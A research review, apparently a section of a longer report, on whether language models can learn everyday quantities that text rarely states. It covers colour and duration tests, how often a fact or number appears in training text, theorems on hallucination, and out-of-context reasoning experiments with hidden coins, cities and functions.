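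Training on images helped models predict the colours of objects. Paik and colleagues trained small networks to read colours from the hidden states of several models, because CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images with captions, is not built to complete sentences. After training on 311 objects, the networks' predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.64 for CLIP and 0.55 for RoBERTa, which was trained only on text.

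At first, making text-only models larger did not seem to help. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, found no benefit from it when they extended the tests to shapes, materials and relative sizes. They also found that text can mislead. In Wikipedia, the most common colour for penguins is blue, because there is a species called the blue penguin. But the models in these early studies had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and most had far fewer.

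Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the colour test with models of up to 540 billion parameters and got a very different result. They gave each model five worked examples and then a sentence such as "It is known that most bananas have the color ___". The table shows results for four versions of GPT-3 on the 198 objects with one typical colour. The model sizes are outside estimates because OpenAI did not publish them.

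| Parameters | Right colour | Correlation with people | Correlation with books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 19.7% | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.3% | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 6.7 billion | 53.5% | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 175 billion | 82.3% | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Picking the colour that appears most often with the object in books would have been right 43.9% of the time. As GPT-3 grew, its answers at first moved closer to both the books and people's judgments. The largest version's answers were closer still to people's judgments but slightly further from the books. PaLM, a Google model, showed a similar pattern and reached 80.8% accuracy. Liu and colleagues examined ten of its remaining errors and found one clear mistake, a red picnic basket. The other nine involved ambiguous questions or flaws in the dataset.

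The worked examples mattered too. Without them, the largest PaLM model scored 53.0%, the same as a version one-seventieth its size scored with them. The examples may have made it clear that the question was about ordinary objects rather than which word a writer would put next.

Liu and colleagues suggest two ways a model could learn that bananas are yellow from text that more often calls them green. It may learn from longer passages that describe the usual colour, which the counts from books miss because they include only colour words directly before the noun. Writers may also mention unusual colours in some contexts and not in others, so a model that learns how people use the word "most" could complete "most bananas" correctly, however often it has read about green ones. The models also learned from different text than Google's books, but Liu and colleagues doubt that this could explain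 such high scores.

Whatever the explanation, large models can be more accurate than the frequencies in their training text would suggest. If the same holds for numbers, they could also estimate quantities such as the weights of dogs more accurately than the unrepresentative values in print would suggest.

It's less clear what the result means for quantities that text never states as numbers. The phrase "yellow banana" is underrepresented in text, but it does appear, and a model only has to choose yellow from a list of 11 colours. To estimate the weight of a kitchen bin, a model has to produce a number that may never have appeared beside the word "bin" in its training text, with no list of answers to choose from. Liu and colleagues note that a model can pass even the colour test by matching objects to colour words, without knowing which colours resemble each other. A model that had only matched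 objects to numbers in this way would have no basis for an estimate when the number was missing from its training text.

### How long things take

Text rarely states how long everyday actions take. Most people know roughly how long it takes to open a door, but hardly anyone writes it down unless something unusual happens, such as the door getting stuck.

Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues (2019) built a test of such knowledge, called MC-TACO, in *"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"*. It has 1,893 questions about time, including 440 about durations. Each question comes with a short passage that does not state the answer, and a model must mark each answer in a list as likely or unlikely. One passage quotes a company chairman, and the question is how long he spoke. BERT marked both "1 hour" and "9 hours" as likely.

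The best version of BERT marked every answer correctly for 42.7% of the questions, and a human expert did so for 75.8%. This scoring is harsh, because a single mistake makes the whole question count as wrong. Duration questions have 9.4 possible answers on average, so a model that judged 90% of answers correctly would get only about 37% of duration questions right, if its mistakes were independent.

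Later models improved less here than on colours. *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It got 28.5% of the MC-TACO questions right without examples and 50.2% with a few. It did among its worst on durations, at around 40%, but duration questions also have the most possible answers. Questions about whether a state of affairs is permanent, on which models did relatively well, have only 3.1 possible answers on average. The scoring could therefore explain much of the difference.

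ChatGPT correctly answered 94% of the school science questions that Bian and colleagues sampled, but only 52% of their sample from MC-TACO. They suggest that this is because textbooks spell out scientific facts, while text rarely states common knowledge about time and social life. This is essentially the hypothesis about unwritten quantities. It is plausible, but they did not count how often text states either kind of fact. The two tests also differ in format and difficulty, and the human expert missed about a quarter of the MC-TACO questions.

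Zhou, Ning and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Common Sense Acquisition with Minimal Supervision*, tried to fix the problem by giving BERT more evidence about time. They searched a large collection of news for sentences that state how long an event lasted, such as "Jack rested for 2 hours", and for sentences that only imply an upper limit. For example, if police surrounded a city "yesterday", the event probably lasted no more than a day. They removed the time expressions and trained BERT to recover them.

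The researchers tested the new model, TacoLM, on other news sentences with the duration removed. Each model had to choose among nine units, from seconds to centuries. BERT's answers were off by 1.33 units on average, and TacoLM's by 0.75.

The limits contributed almost nothing to this. When Zhou and colleagues left them out, along with clues about which events happened during others, the error rose only to 0.77. Correcting for what writers choose to mention mattered more. "Years" appeared about ten times as often as "seconds" in the training sentences, so they gave the rarer units extra weight; without this correction, the error was 0.84. The test sets were small, however, and a larger model might make better use of limits.

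A second test used a dataset of people's estimates of how long events lasted. BERT was off by 1.77 units and TacoLM by 1.49. A third version of BERT, trained more simply on the same news sentences, was off by 2.06. That version had beaten ordinary BERT at recovering durations that journalists had printed, with an error of 1.21, but it was worse at matching people's estimates. This result is expected if printed durations are unrepresentative. It is only suggestive, however, because the second test had just 142 events and the simpler training also mixed up durations with other information about time.

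On MC-TACO itself, TacoLM barely helped. It got 34.6% of the duration questions right, and BERT got 33.4%.

### Newer models

NumerSense, the colour test and MC-TACO seem to have no scores for models from 2025 or 2026. Research on models and numbers has largely moved on to other failures. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses models that rank 9.11 above 9.9 or make mistakes when adding large numbers. These are problems with handling numerals, and fixing them all would not ensure that a model could estimate how long it takes to open a door.

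*Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer durations that text leaves unstated. The researchers collected 4,312 tweets from 2020, each with a picture and the name of a city, and left out any that stated a duration. Models had to judge whether the writer would stay in the city for less than a day, for up to 30 days or for longer. Yu and colleagues report that the best models struggled, even when prompted to reason in several steps.

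It is hard to know how much of this was due to errors by the models. The right answers came partly from online workers and partly from four language models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before Yu and colleagues resolved the disagreements, the workers and the models agreed on only 36% of the tweets. For almost a third, the workers thought the writer would leave within a day, while the models predicted a stay of more than 30 days. The task also depends mostly on whether the writer lives in the city, and a model could get that wrong even if it can estimate accurately how long holidays last.

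## Do models do better with numbers they have seen more often?

Older language models were much better at arithmetic with common numbers than with rare ones. Models also tend to answer factual questions more accurately when the answer appears more often in their training text, and one experiment suggests that the text causes this. But most of this research concerns sums or names, so it is only indirect evidence about how models estimate everyday quantities.

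### Arithmetic with common numbers

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested three open models: GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and two smaller GPT-Neo models. All three were trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 GB of English text, so the researchers could count how often each number appeared in the training data.

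They counted every whole number of up to six digits. They also counted how often two terms, such as "24" and "hours", appeared within five words of each other. Then they asked questions like "What is 24 times 18?" or "What is 24 hours in minutes?", usually after showing the model a few worked examples. Their main measure was the *performance gap*:

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy on the most frequent 10\%} - \text{accuracy on the least frequent 10\%}$$

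The table shows results for GPT-J with eight worked examples. For arithmetic, the gap depends on how often the first number appears in the Pile. For conversions, it depends on how often the number appears near the unit.

| Task | Overall accuracy | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 42.9% | 74.6 |
| Addition | 89.6% | 16.3 |
| Minutes to seconds | 49.9% | 72.1 |
| Years to months | 45.4% | 55.0 |
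| Decades to years | 99.6% | 0.0 |

Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model would do about equally well with any two-digit number if it had really learned to multiply. They suspect that GPT-J was partly matching patterns from its training text.

Frequency may not explain the whole gap, because frequent numbers are also smaller and rounder. The multiplication test used about 100 different first numbers, so the most frequent tenth contained only about ten, probably mostly single digits or round numbers. Multiplying 3 by 18 takes fewer steps than multiplying 87 by 18, however often a model has seen either number. Size isn't the only factor, since GPT-J was over 20 points more accurate with 24 than with 23. But 23 is prime and 24 has many factors, which may also make 24 easier to multiply. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and accept that other differences may contribute.

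The gap also depends on how hard the task is. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, and GPT-J was almost always right, which left little room for a gap. Very low accuracy on hard tasks also limits the gap. When the researchers replaced "times" with the symbol #, the model had to work out the operation from the examples. As the number of examples increased from two to 16, its accuracy rose from 3.1% to 11.0% and the gap grew from 14.1 to 39.6 points. Razeghi and colleagues took such growth as a further sign of pattern matching, but at 3.1% accuracy the gap could not have exceeded 31 points.

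For unwritten quantities, the study's main limitation is that it counted numbers regardless of what they described. The numeral 8,849 is rare, but a model can easily learn that it is the height of Everest because text so often puts the two together. Seeing an extremely common numeral such as 5 does not teach a model the weight of a full kitchen bin, even if the bin weighs 5 kg. Even the numbers classed as rare in these tests appeared millions of times in the Pile, whereas the weight of a bin may appear a handful of times or never.

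In newer models, this problem has largely disappeared for small numbers. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), versions of an open model got 97.7% to 99.6% of problems with two-digit numbers right, though they did worse with four and six digits. Even if all the two-digit mistakes had been in the tenth of problems with the rarest numbers, accuracy on those problems would have been at most 23 points lower than on the rest.

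Training on text that contains numbers still helps models with arithmetic. *Nothing from Something* (2026) compared a model trained on text without numbers or arithmetic symbols with one trained on the same amount of ordinary text. The model trained on ordinary text was significantly better at predicting the text of arithmetic problems. This is evidence that seeing numbers and symbols in training causes the improvement, but the comparison doesn't show whether models do better with common numbers than with rare ones.

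### Facts that few documents state

Research on facts comes closer to the question, because it counts how often text connects a thing with the answer. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took quiz questions, such as which city the poet Dante was born in, and counted the training documents that mention both the subject (Dante) and the answer (Florence). BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

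Documents that mention only the subject or only the answer seem to matter much less. When the subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times, the number of documents mentioning just one of them no longer predicted accuracy. If the same is true of quantities as of names, the many pages that mention kitchen bins without giving a weight won't help a model recall the weight. They might still help it estimate the weight, but these quiz questions don't test estimation.

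Models may do worse on questions about rare facts because those questions are harder. Kandpal and colleagues reject this explanation because people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data. But those people had the relevant text in front of them, so their accuracy shows only that the answers to these questions were no harder to find in a text.

Their stronger evidence comes from changing the training data. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305 GB collection of web text. They then took 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of any of these questions, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did much worse on questions that had had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had had only a few. The deletions removed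 about 30% of C4, so the new model also had less training, which probably explains a little of the drop. The rest of the drop is good evidence that reading a fact more often makes a model more likely to recall it.

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect of frequency inside models. For some kinds of fact, a single linear formula can convert a model's hidden state for the subject into its hidden state for the answer, so the same formula would take France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo. Such formulas worked reliably once subjects and answers had appeared together in the training data an average of about 1,000 times for the open model OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. How far into training this happened made no difference.

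However, a model can answer correctly without such a formula. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, even though a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. So a model can recall a fact without meeting these thresholds.

The newest models have learned far more rare facts, but they can't always recall them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply the missing piece when given the passage leading up to it. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Yet without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25% to 33% of them when asked in several different ways. Storage rates for popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points, but recall rates often differed by more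 than 25 points. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

Reasoning helps much less if a model never stored the fact. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), reasoning raised the share of obscure facts that Gemma-4-12B knew in English from 10.0% to only 11.7%. A subject's popularity matters more for some models than others. *Beyond Questions* (2026) found that Llama 4 Scout could produce only 6% to 8% of the facts about a subject, whether popular or obscure.

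All these facts are in print somewhere, so the results concern facts that are rarely written down. If a quantity has never been written down, a model may have no figure to recall.

### Counting numerals beside a noun

To repeat such studies with quantities, a researcher would have to count how often a model's training text states each quantity as a number, which is possible only if that text is public. Public collections include the Pile, C4, Dolma (about 2 trillion tokens), which OLMo-7B learned from, and OLMo-mix-1124, the main training text of OLMo 2.

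Several tools can search text on this scale:

- *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index of 1.4 trillion tokens that can count any string of words, and find every place it occurs, in less than 20 milliseconds on average.
- What's In My Big Data, which Merullo and colleagues used for GPT-J, counts how many documents contain two terms together.
- Batch Search, which they built themselves, counts terms in the exact stretches of text that a model processed during training. It can therefore show how often a model had seen a pair of terms by any point in training. A search for 10,000 terms in Dolma took about a day on 900 processors.

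No single search will find every statement of a bin's weight, because writers can put it as "the bin weighs 5 kg", "a 5kg bin" or "five kilos of rubbish". It would be better to find every mention of "kitchen bin" and then pick out the measurements nearby, as Elazar and colleagues did to build Distributions over Quantities. Someone would still have to check a sample by hand, since "5 kg" might be the weight of an empty bin. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of their documents by hand, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% were partly relevant. The share with enough information would probably be lower for numerals, because a page that mentions both "bin" and "5" is less likely to state the bin's weight than a page that mentions both Dante and Florence is to state his birthplace.

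A crude count can also miss an effect. *MemoReason* (2026) used Infini-gram to test whether replacing real names in a document with invented ones hurts a model's performance more when the real names are common. It averaged the counts of all the names in each document and found no clear relationship, but notes that this does not rule one out.

When a company keeps its training data secret, researchers can't count how often a quantity appears in it, but counts from open collections may be a fair substitute. Kandpal and colleagues ranked quiz questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five collections, including Wikipedia. The rankings agreed closely, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. A quantity that is rare in several open collections is therefore probably rare in a secret one too.

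### Fame and size

A model can also get a thing's size wrong because of how often text mentions it. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times France's area, but France appears about three times as often in OLMo 2's training data.

Early in training, models tended to choose the country they had read about more. Later they tended to choose whichever country came first or last in the question. The versions of OLMo 2 with 13 and 32 billion parameters went on to learn the true sizes, but those with 1 and 7 billion never did.

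Larger countries get more mentions, so the more familiar name is a reasonable guess for the larger country. But early in training, the largest OLMo 2 model also chose the more familiar name on most tasks that asked for the *smaller* of two things, where it was usually wrong. To test the cause, Chan and colleagues trained small models on text in which each country appeared about equally often, plus some sentences stating which of two countries is larger. These models had a much weaker early preference for familiar names and learned the true sizes sooner.

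Fully trained models keep some of this bias. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, had ten open models compare rivers by length, buildings by height and eight other kinds of things. After the researchers balanced the other cues, the models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to answer correctly when the larger thing was also the more popular one. But the bias may affect comparisons more than estimates. When the researchers asked for each number separately, the models' answers put the pairs in the right order more often than their direct comparisons did.

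### Confidence about obscure subjects

Errors about obscure subjects would do less harm if models were less confident about those subjects, but in the tests so far their confidence does not fall enough.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six models who directed a film or performed a song, and asked some of the models where a basketball player was born. They measured confidence as the probability a model gave to the tokens of its answer. After allowing for other signals, confidence rose only slightly with the popularity of the film, song or player, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.26. For films and songs, confidence depended more on how often the model's answer appears alongside the title in Wikipedia. This was usually true even when the answer was wrong.

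The models' average confidence in their wrong answers was 0.765. A correction based on popularity lowered this to 0.254 and cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.356 to 0.050. Some of the improvement may come from using questions with known answers to adjust confidence, which can help even without popularity data.

About 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, depending on the topic, named a person or place more popular than the right answer. But fame does not always explain mistakes. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models chose between two scientists. The wrong scientist was more famous in 61% of all the questions, but in only 45% to 57% of the questions models got wrong.

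Rare diseases are a more extreme case. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), the average gap between a 32-billion-parameter model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.42 for less rare diseases and 0.73 for the rarest. Models working without a search tool named the right disease in at most 5% of the rarest cases, so a gap that large is almost certainly overconfidence. The model's confidence still helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. In about 90% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer about the rarest diseases, the model was more confident in the right one.

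None of these tests asked for an estimate of a quantity. For estimates, the equivalent of giving a popular wrong answer might be giving the figure for something better documented, such as the weight of a wheelie bin when asked about a kitchen bin. If confidence works the same way for numbers, a model could give such a figure with fairly high confidence.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) argues mathematically that base models, which have had only pretraining, must make mistakes about rare facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

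Suppose a model's training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Some people appear thousands of times, but 20 million of the statements are about someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text never gives that person's birthday. By the same logic, there is about a 20% chance that one more statement of this kind would be about a person whose birthday the model had never seen. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised.

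Nothing else in the text reveals these missing birthdays, so the model can only guess. Because it has learned to imitate text that gives dates, it will write a date anyway, and the date will almost always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate} \geq s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here s is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration. In the example, s is 0.2, E is 364 and N is 100 million:

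$$\text{error rate} \geq 0.200 - 0.005 - 0.015 - \delta = 0.18 - \delta$$

So if the model is perfectly calibrated, it will get at least 18% of birthdays wrong when the questions mention each person, famous or not, as often as the training text does. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be 0.90 and the formula would not guarantee any errors.

In this proof, "calibrated" has an unusual meaning, roughly that the model gives its more likely answers the same total probability as they have in its training text. A model that answered "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person would make no errors, but it would count as miscalibrated by about 0.2, because the training text contains dates instead. The theorem therefore does not show that a model must be wrong or overconfident after further training. Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of such errors partly to how developers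 test models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so models score better on average by guessing.

Experiments support the general pattern. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple language models on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0% to 50%. The false share stayed below the share of facts seen once, which is consistent with the theorem because the models also became less well calibrated. Deliberately making models miscalibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced false statements by up to 40%.

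### Elephants and phone numbers

The theorem assumes that facts are *arbitrary*, meaning that each right answer is random and unrelated to the others. Phone numbers are nearly arbitrary, since nobody can work out a stranger's number from other people's. Kalai and Vempala contrast arbitrary facts with *systematic* ones, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523, which a model can get right by learning a rule. They see no statistical reason why models should get systematic facts wrong.

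No rule gives an elephant's exact weight, but clues without numerals, such as the fact that moving an elephant takes a lorry, rule out most wrong answers. The same is true of the weight of a full kitchen bin, which a person can usually lift with one hand.

Many quantities are arbitrary only in their last digits. Suppose a model has never seen the height of a certain Himalayan peak but can infer that it is between 7,000 metres and Everest's 8,849. A guess of 7,800 metres would almost certainly be wrong to the nearest metre, so the theorem would count it as an error. But its log error would be at most 0.055, which would be excellent for an estimate about a kitchen bin. The model could also avoid a false claim by giving the whole range.

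The argument about facts seen once is therefore strongest for exact figures that people normally look up, such as the height of an obscure peak to the metre. It gives little reason to expect models to be bad at rough estimates of everyday quantities, as long as the text contains enough clues and the model can combine them.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) adapts the theory to cases where clues make some unseen statements more plausible than others. If each plausible statement has a 50% chance of being true, a model that proposes such statements should produce about one new truth for every falsehood. The researchers trained models to propose materials with given properties, and tested them on materials that scientists first reported after the models' original training data ended. The models made more correct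 proposals when more of the facts in their training examples appeared only once, the same condition that leads to more errors about birthdays. However, everyday quantities may offer weaker clues than materials, which follow chemical patterns.

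## Can a model learn a quantity that its training text never states?

A model can learn, at least roughly, a quantity that its training text never states. Models trained on text that only implies a number can often identify its direction and sometimes its approximate size, but they are much less reliable at producing the exact number. The experiments that show this are the closest thing so far to a controlled test of unstated quantities, because the researchers write the training text and can make sure that no document gives the answer.

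The main study is Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*. Their method had four steps:

1. They chose a hidden fact, such as how often a certain coin lands heads, and gave the coin a meaningless name so that the model could not have read about it before.
2. They generated thousands of short documents. Each contained one small piece of evidence about the fact, and none stated it.
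3. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, on these documents.
4. They asked the model about the fact, with none of the documents in the prompt and no written reasoning before the answer.

The model therefore had to rely on what it had learned in training. Researchers call this *inductive out-of-context reasoning*.

### Four coins

Each model learned about four coins, with names such as KLS and MPQ. Two were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. The biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time for half of the models and 80% of the time for the other half.

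Each training document was a few lines of code that flipped one coin once, followed by the result. In the simplest version, the result was "H" or "T". In another, the code placed a bet on the flip, and the result was "success" or "fail". There were 1,500 documents for each coin, and training went through the full set four times.

Treutlein and colleagues trained 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and eight of GPT-4 in this way and asked them six kinds of question. The baseline was usually the score from guessing. When the question was whether a coin was biased, the baseline was how often the model called fair coins biased, so a model that called every coin biased would not beat it.

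| Question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Is this coin more or less likely to land heads? | Above baseline | Very good |
| Will you bet 25 or 75 on heads? | Above baseline | Very good |
| Which of the four coins should I flip to get heads? | Above baseline | Very good |
| Is this coin fair or biased? | No better than baseline | Very good |
| Did it land heads 70 or 80 times in 100? | Above baseline, but low | Above baseline, but low |
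| Write code that sets its chance of heads | Above baseline, but low | Above baseline, but low |

GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5 at using what it had learned, but no better at giving the number. The last test was also lenient. It accepted any answer within 0.1 of the true probability, so a model could write 0.75 for either kind of heads-favouring coin and be marked correct.

When they had to choose between 70 and 80, all the models preferred 80, including those trained on coins with a 70% bias, so the preferred answer alone didn't show which bias a model had learned from. But the models trained on coins with an 80% bias preferred 80 more strongly. From the strength of this preference, Treutlein and colleagues could identify the bias for 22 of the 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4. Even an ideal statistician would need at least 122 flips to tell the two biases apart 90%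 of the time, so the models must have combined evidence from many documents.

GPT-3.5 did no better than baseline on the coin questions when the flips were in its prompt, even with up to 200 training documents. Counting the flips in writing first would have made the task much easier, but the model was not allowed to do so.

### Predicting a rate and stating it

Nothing in the coin documents mentions a percentage, but training still rewards a model for learning one. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 documents about a coin end in heads. If the model gives heads a probability of p, its average penalty in training is

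$$L(p) = -0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

The average penalty is lowest, at 0.61, when p is 0.7. A model that treats the coin as fair has an average penalty of 0.69. So a model that minimizes this penalty will give heads a probability of 70%.

Giving the figure "70%" takes a further step, because training on flips never rewards the model for answering questions about the coin's bias. To answer one, the model has to connect its tendency to predict heads after "KLS" with what it has already learned about words like "probability" and "biased".

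The models had trouble even with the first step. For a coin that landed on one side 70% of the time, they gave that side an average probability of about 82%. For an 80% coin, they gave about 97%. A lack of evidence can't explain these overestimates, since 1,500 flips are enough to estimate a rate to within two or three percentage points. On an 80% coin, a prediction of 97% has an average penalty of 0.73, which is worse than the penalty for treating the coin as fair.

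An error like this matters most for rare outcomes. When a coin was weighted to land on one side 80% of the time, the models gave the other side a probability of 3% instead of 20%. That is a log10 error of 0.82, or almost an order of magnitude.

The exaggeration also makes the models' answers harder to interpret. If a model predicts heads 82% of the time, the answer "80" describes its predictions better than "70" does. So the models may have learned the wrong rate and then reported it fairly accurately, or they may have been biased toward the answer "80". Treutlein and colleagues tried to settle this by scoring the answers against the learned rates instead of the true ones. For the written probabilities, this raised GPT-4's score but lowered GPT-3.5's, so they called the result inconclusive.

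They suggest that the exaggeration may come from an undisclosed feature of OpenAI's fine-tuning service or from the earlier training that turned these models into assistants. That training tends to make a model concentrate its probability on a single answer.

More evidence now supports the second explanation. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It chose A in all 200 attempts. They also measured the gap between requested and actual shares, defined as the share of answers that would have to change to match the request. In the open model OLMo 2, the average gap grew at every stage of assistant training, from 0.24 after pretraining to 0.44 at the end. In another model, a large amount of further pretraining without instructions did not widen the gap.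 Repeating the coin task on a model that has had only pretraining would be a more direct test.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that models without assistant training generally gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, whatever bias the prompt stated. But a general preference for heads can't explain the results of Treutlein and colleagues, because their models exaggerated a bias towards tails as much as a bias towards heads.

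A model that learns from single cases need not exaggerate. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared models' predictions with what people did in economic games and personality surveys. Predictions from the leading general-purpose models varied only 53% to 70% as much as people's answers. Those from Centaur, a model further trained on psychology experiments, varied 93% as much, but Centaur was among the worst at predicting what a particular person would do.

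A model can also be better at stating a rate than at following it. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the 70/30 split, it did so correctly, although this took little more than repeating the prompt. In a harder test, they had GPT-4o answer each of 100 questions from American opinion surveys as 100 different people. On average, 46% of its answers would have had to change to match the survey results. When they instead asked it to estimate the share of people choosing each option, the gap fell to 22%. The survey organisation publishes such results, so GPT-4o may have read some of them. Still, how often a model gives an answer and the percentage it would state for that answer are poor guides to each other.

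### Cities and functions

In another task by Treutlein and colleagues, the training text was full of numbers and the hidden fact was a name. Documents gave the distance or direction between a hidden city, such as "City 50337" (Paris), and known cities at least 2,000 km away. The distances contained random errors of up to 200 km, and each of the five hidden cities had about 5,000 documents.

When asked to name the hidden city, GPT-3.5 answered correctly 56% of the time on average, and GPT-4 did much better. This is easier than estimating an unwritten quantity in one respect, because the model had already read a great deal about Paris and only had to recognise it. Paris's fame also helped. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, even when the documents included distances to nearby Turkish cities.

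A third task did require a number. The documents gave inputs and outputs of simple functions with random names, and GPT-3.5 had to write down each function's formula. It was right about 65% of the time for x − 1 but almost never for x + 5, often answering x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. Treutlein and colleagues could not explain the difference. In a separate experiment with larger numbers, GPT-3.5 could even write down x + 883.

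This test is less strict than the coin task, because a document that gives the output for an input of zero also gives the hidden constant. For x + 5, the training data probably contained about a dozen such documents, and the model still got the formula wrong. With the larger numbers, each input appeared less than once on average, so the model must usually have worked out the constant from other examples.

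The scoring was also much stricter than a test of estimation would be. An answer of x + 3 counted as wrong, but guessing 3 when the truth is 5 is a log error of only 0.22, which would be decent for an estimate of a kitchen bin's weight in kilograms.

### The weights behind a choice

Later work has mostly asked models for verbal answers rather than numbers. In the reading list *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026), who worked on the coin task, gives the example of a model trained to make risky financial choices. The training text never mentions risk, but the model afterwards describes itself as "risk-loving".

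*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) is the closest follow-up with a numerical answer. The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each had five random weights between −100 and 100, which determined how much the character cared about things like ceiling height. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights.

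They then measured the two steps separately. To see what the models had learned, they gave the models new choices and calculated which weights best explained the answers. These weights had correlations with the true weights of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. They also asked the models for the weights directly. The stated weights matched the ones the models actually used much less closely, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.50. Before fine-tuning, the models' answers had almost no correlation with these weights, so the stated weights weren't just guesses about what most people want in a flat.

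A correlation of 0.54 means that GPT-4o's stated weights are far from precise. If the weights it used were spread evenly from −100 to 100, their standard deviation would be 58, and knowing a stated weight would reduce the typical error in guessing the weight used from 58 points to about 49. Correlation also ignores scale, so a model that stated every weight at half its true size would still have a correlation of 1.

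Plunkett and colleagues gave the models practice at stating weights by showing them the correct weights for half of the characters, then tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best result the researchers know of for people describing their own choices, about 0.80. The models had received no new evidence about the characters in the test, so they must already have had information they had not stated.

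### From coins to kitchen bins

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat these results for the city and function tasks on an open model, Google's Gemma 3 12B. The model could answer hardly any questions about the hidden facts when they adjusted all of its layers, but when they adjusted only one well-chosen layer, it did well on a function and had some success with cities.

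Wang and colleagues found that this single-layer training mostly shifted the model's hidden states in one fixed direction, whatever the text. They suggest that the model already has a concept such as Tokyo, and that training teaches it to activate that concept when the code name appears. If so, this kind of learning should work best when the model already represents the answer well, which is clearly true of Tokyo but may not be true of a weight of about 5 kg.

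Ordinary text also provides much weaker evidence than these experiments did. The coin training data covered only a few coins, with 1,500 documents for each in nearly the same format and no irrelevant text. In pretraining data, clues about the weight of a kitchen bin are scattered among trillions of words about other things. Treutlein and colleagues expect this to make learning harder, though they note that more varied text could also help. When they removed the names of the functions and mixed two functions together, GPT-3.5 did poorly at identifying them, though still better than chance.

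The coin documents also had no reporting bias, because every flip had the same chance of appearing, whatever the result. If writers were twice as likely to mention heads as tails, a coin that landed heads 70% of the time would show heads in 82% of the reported flips. A model that learned perfectly from that text would be as wrong as the models in the experiment.

These studies show that a model can learn a quantity that its training text never states as a number. They don't show how well models learn everyday quantities in pretraining, and there seem to be no results for the coin task on models from 2025 or 2026. The studies also measured only the accuracy of single answers, not of ranges.

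## Do models hold better estimates than they write down?

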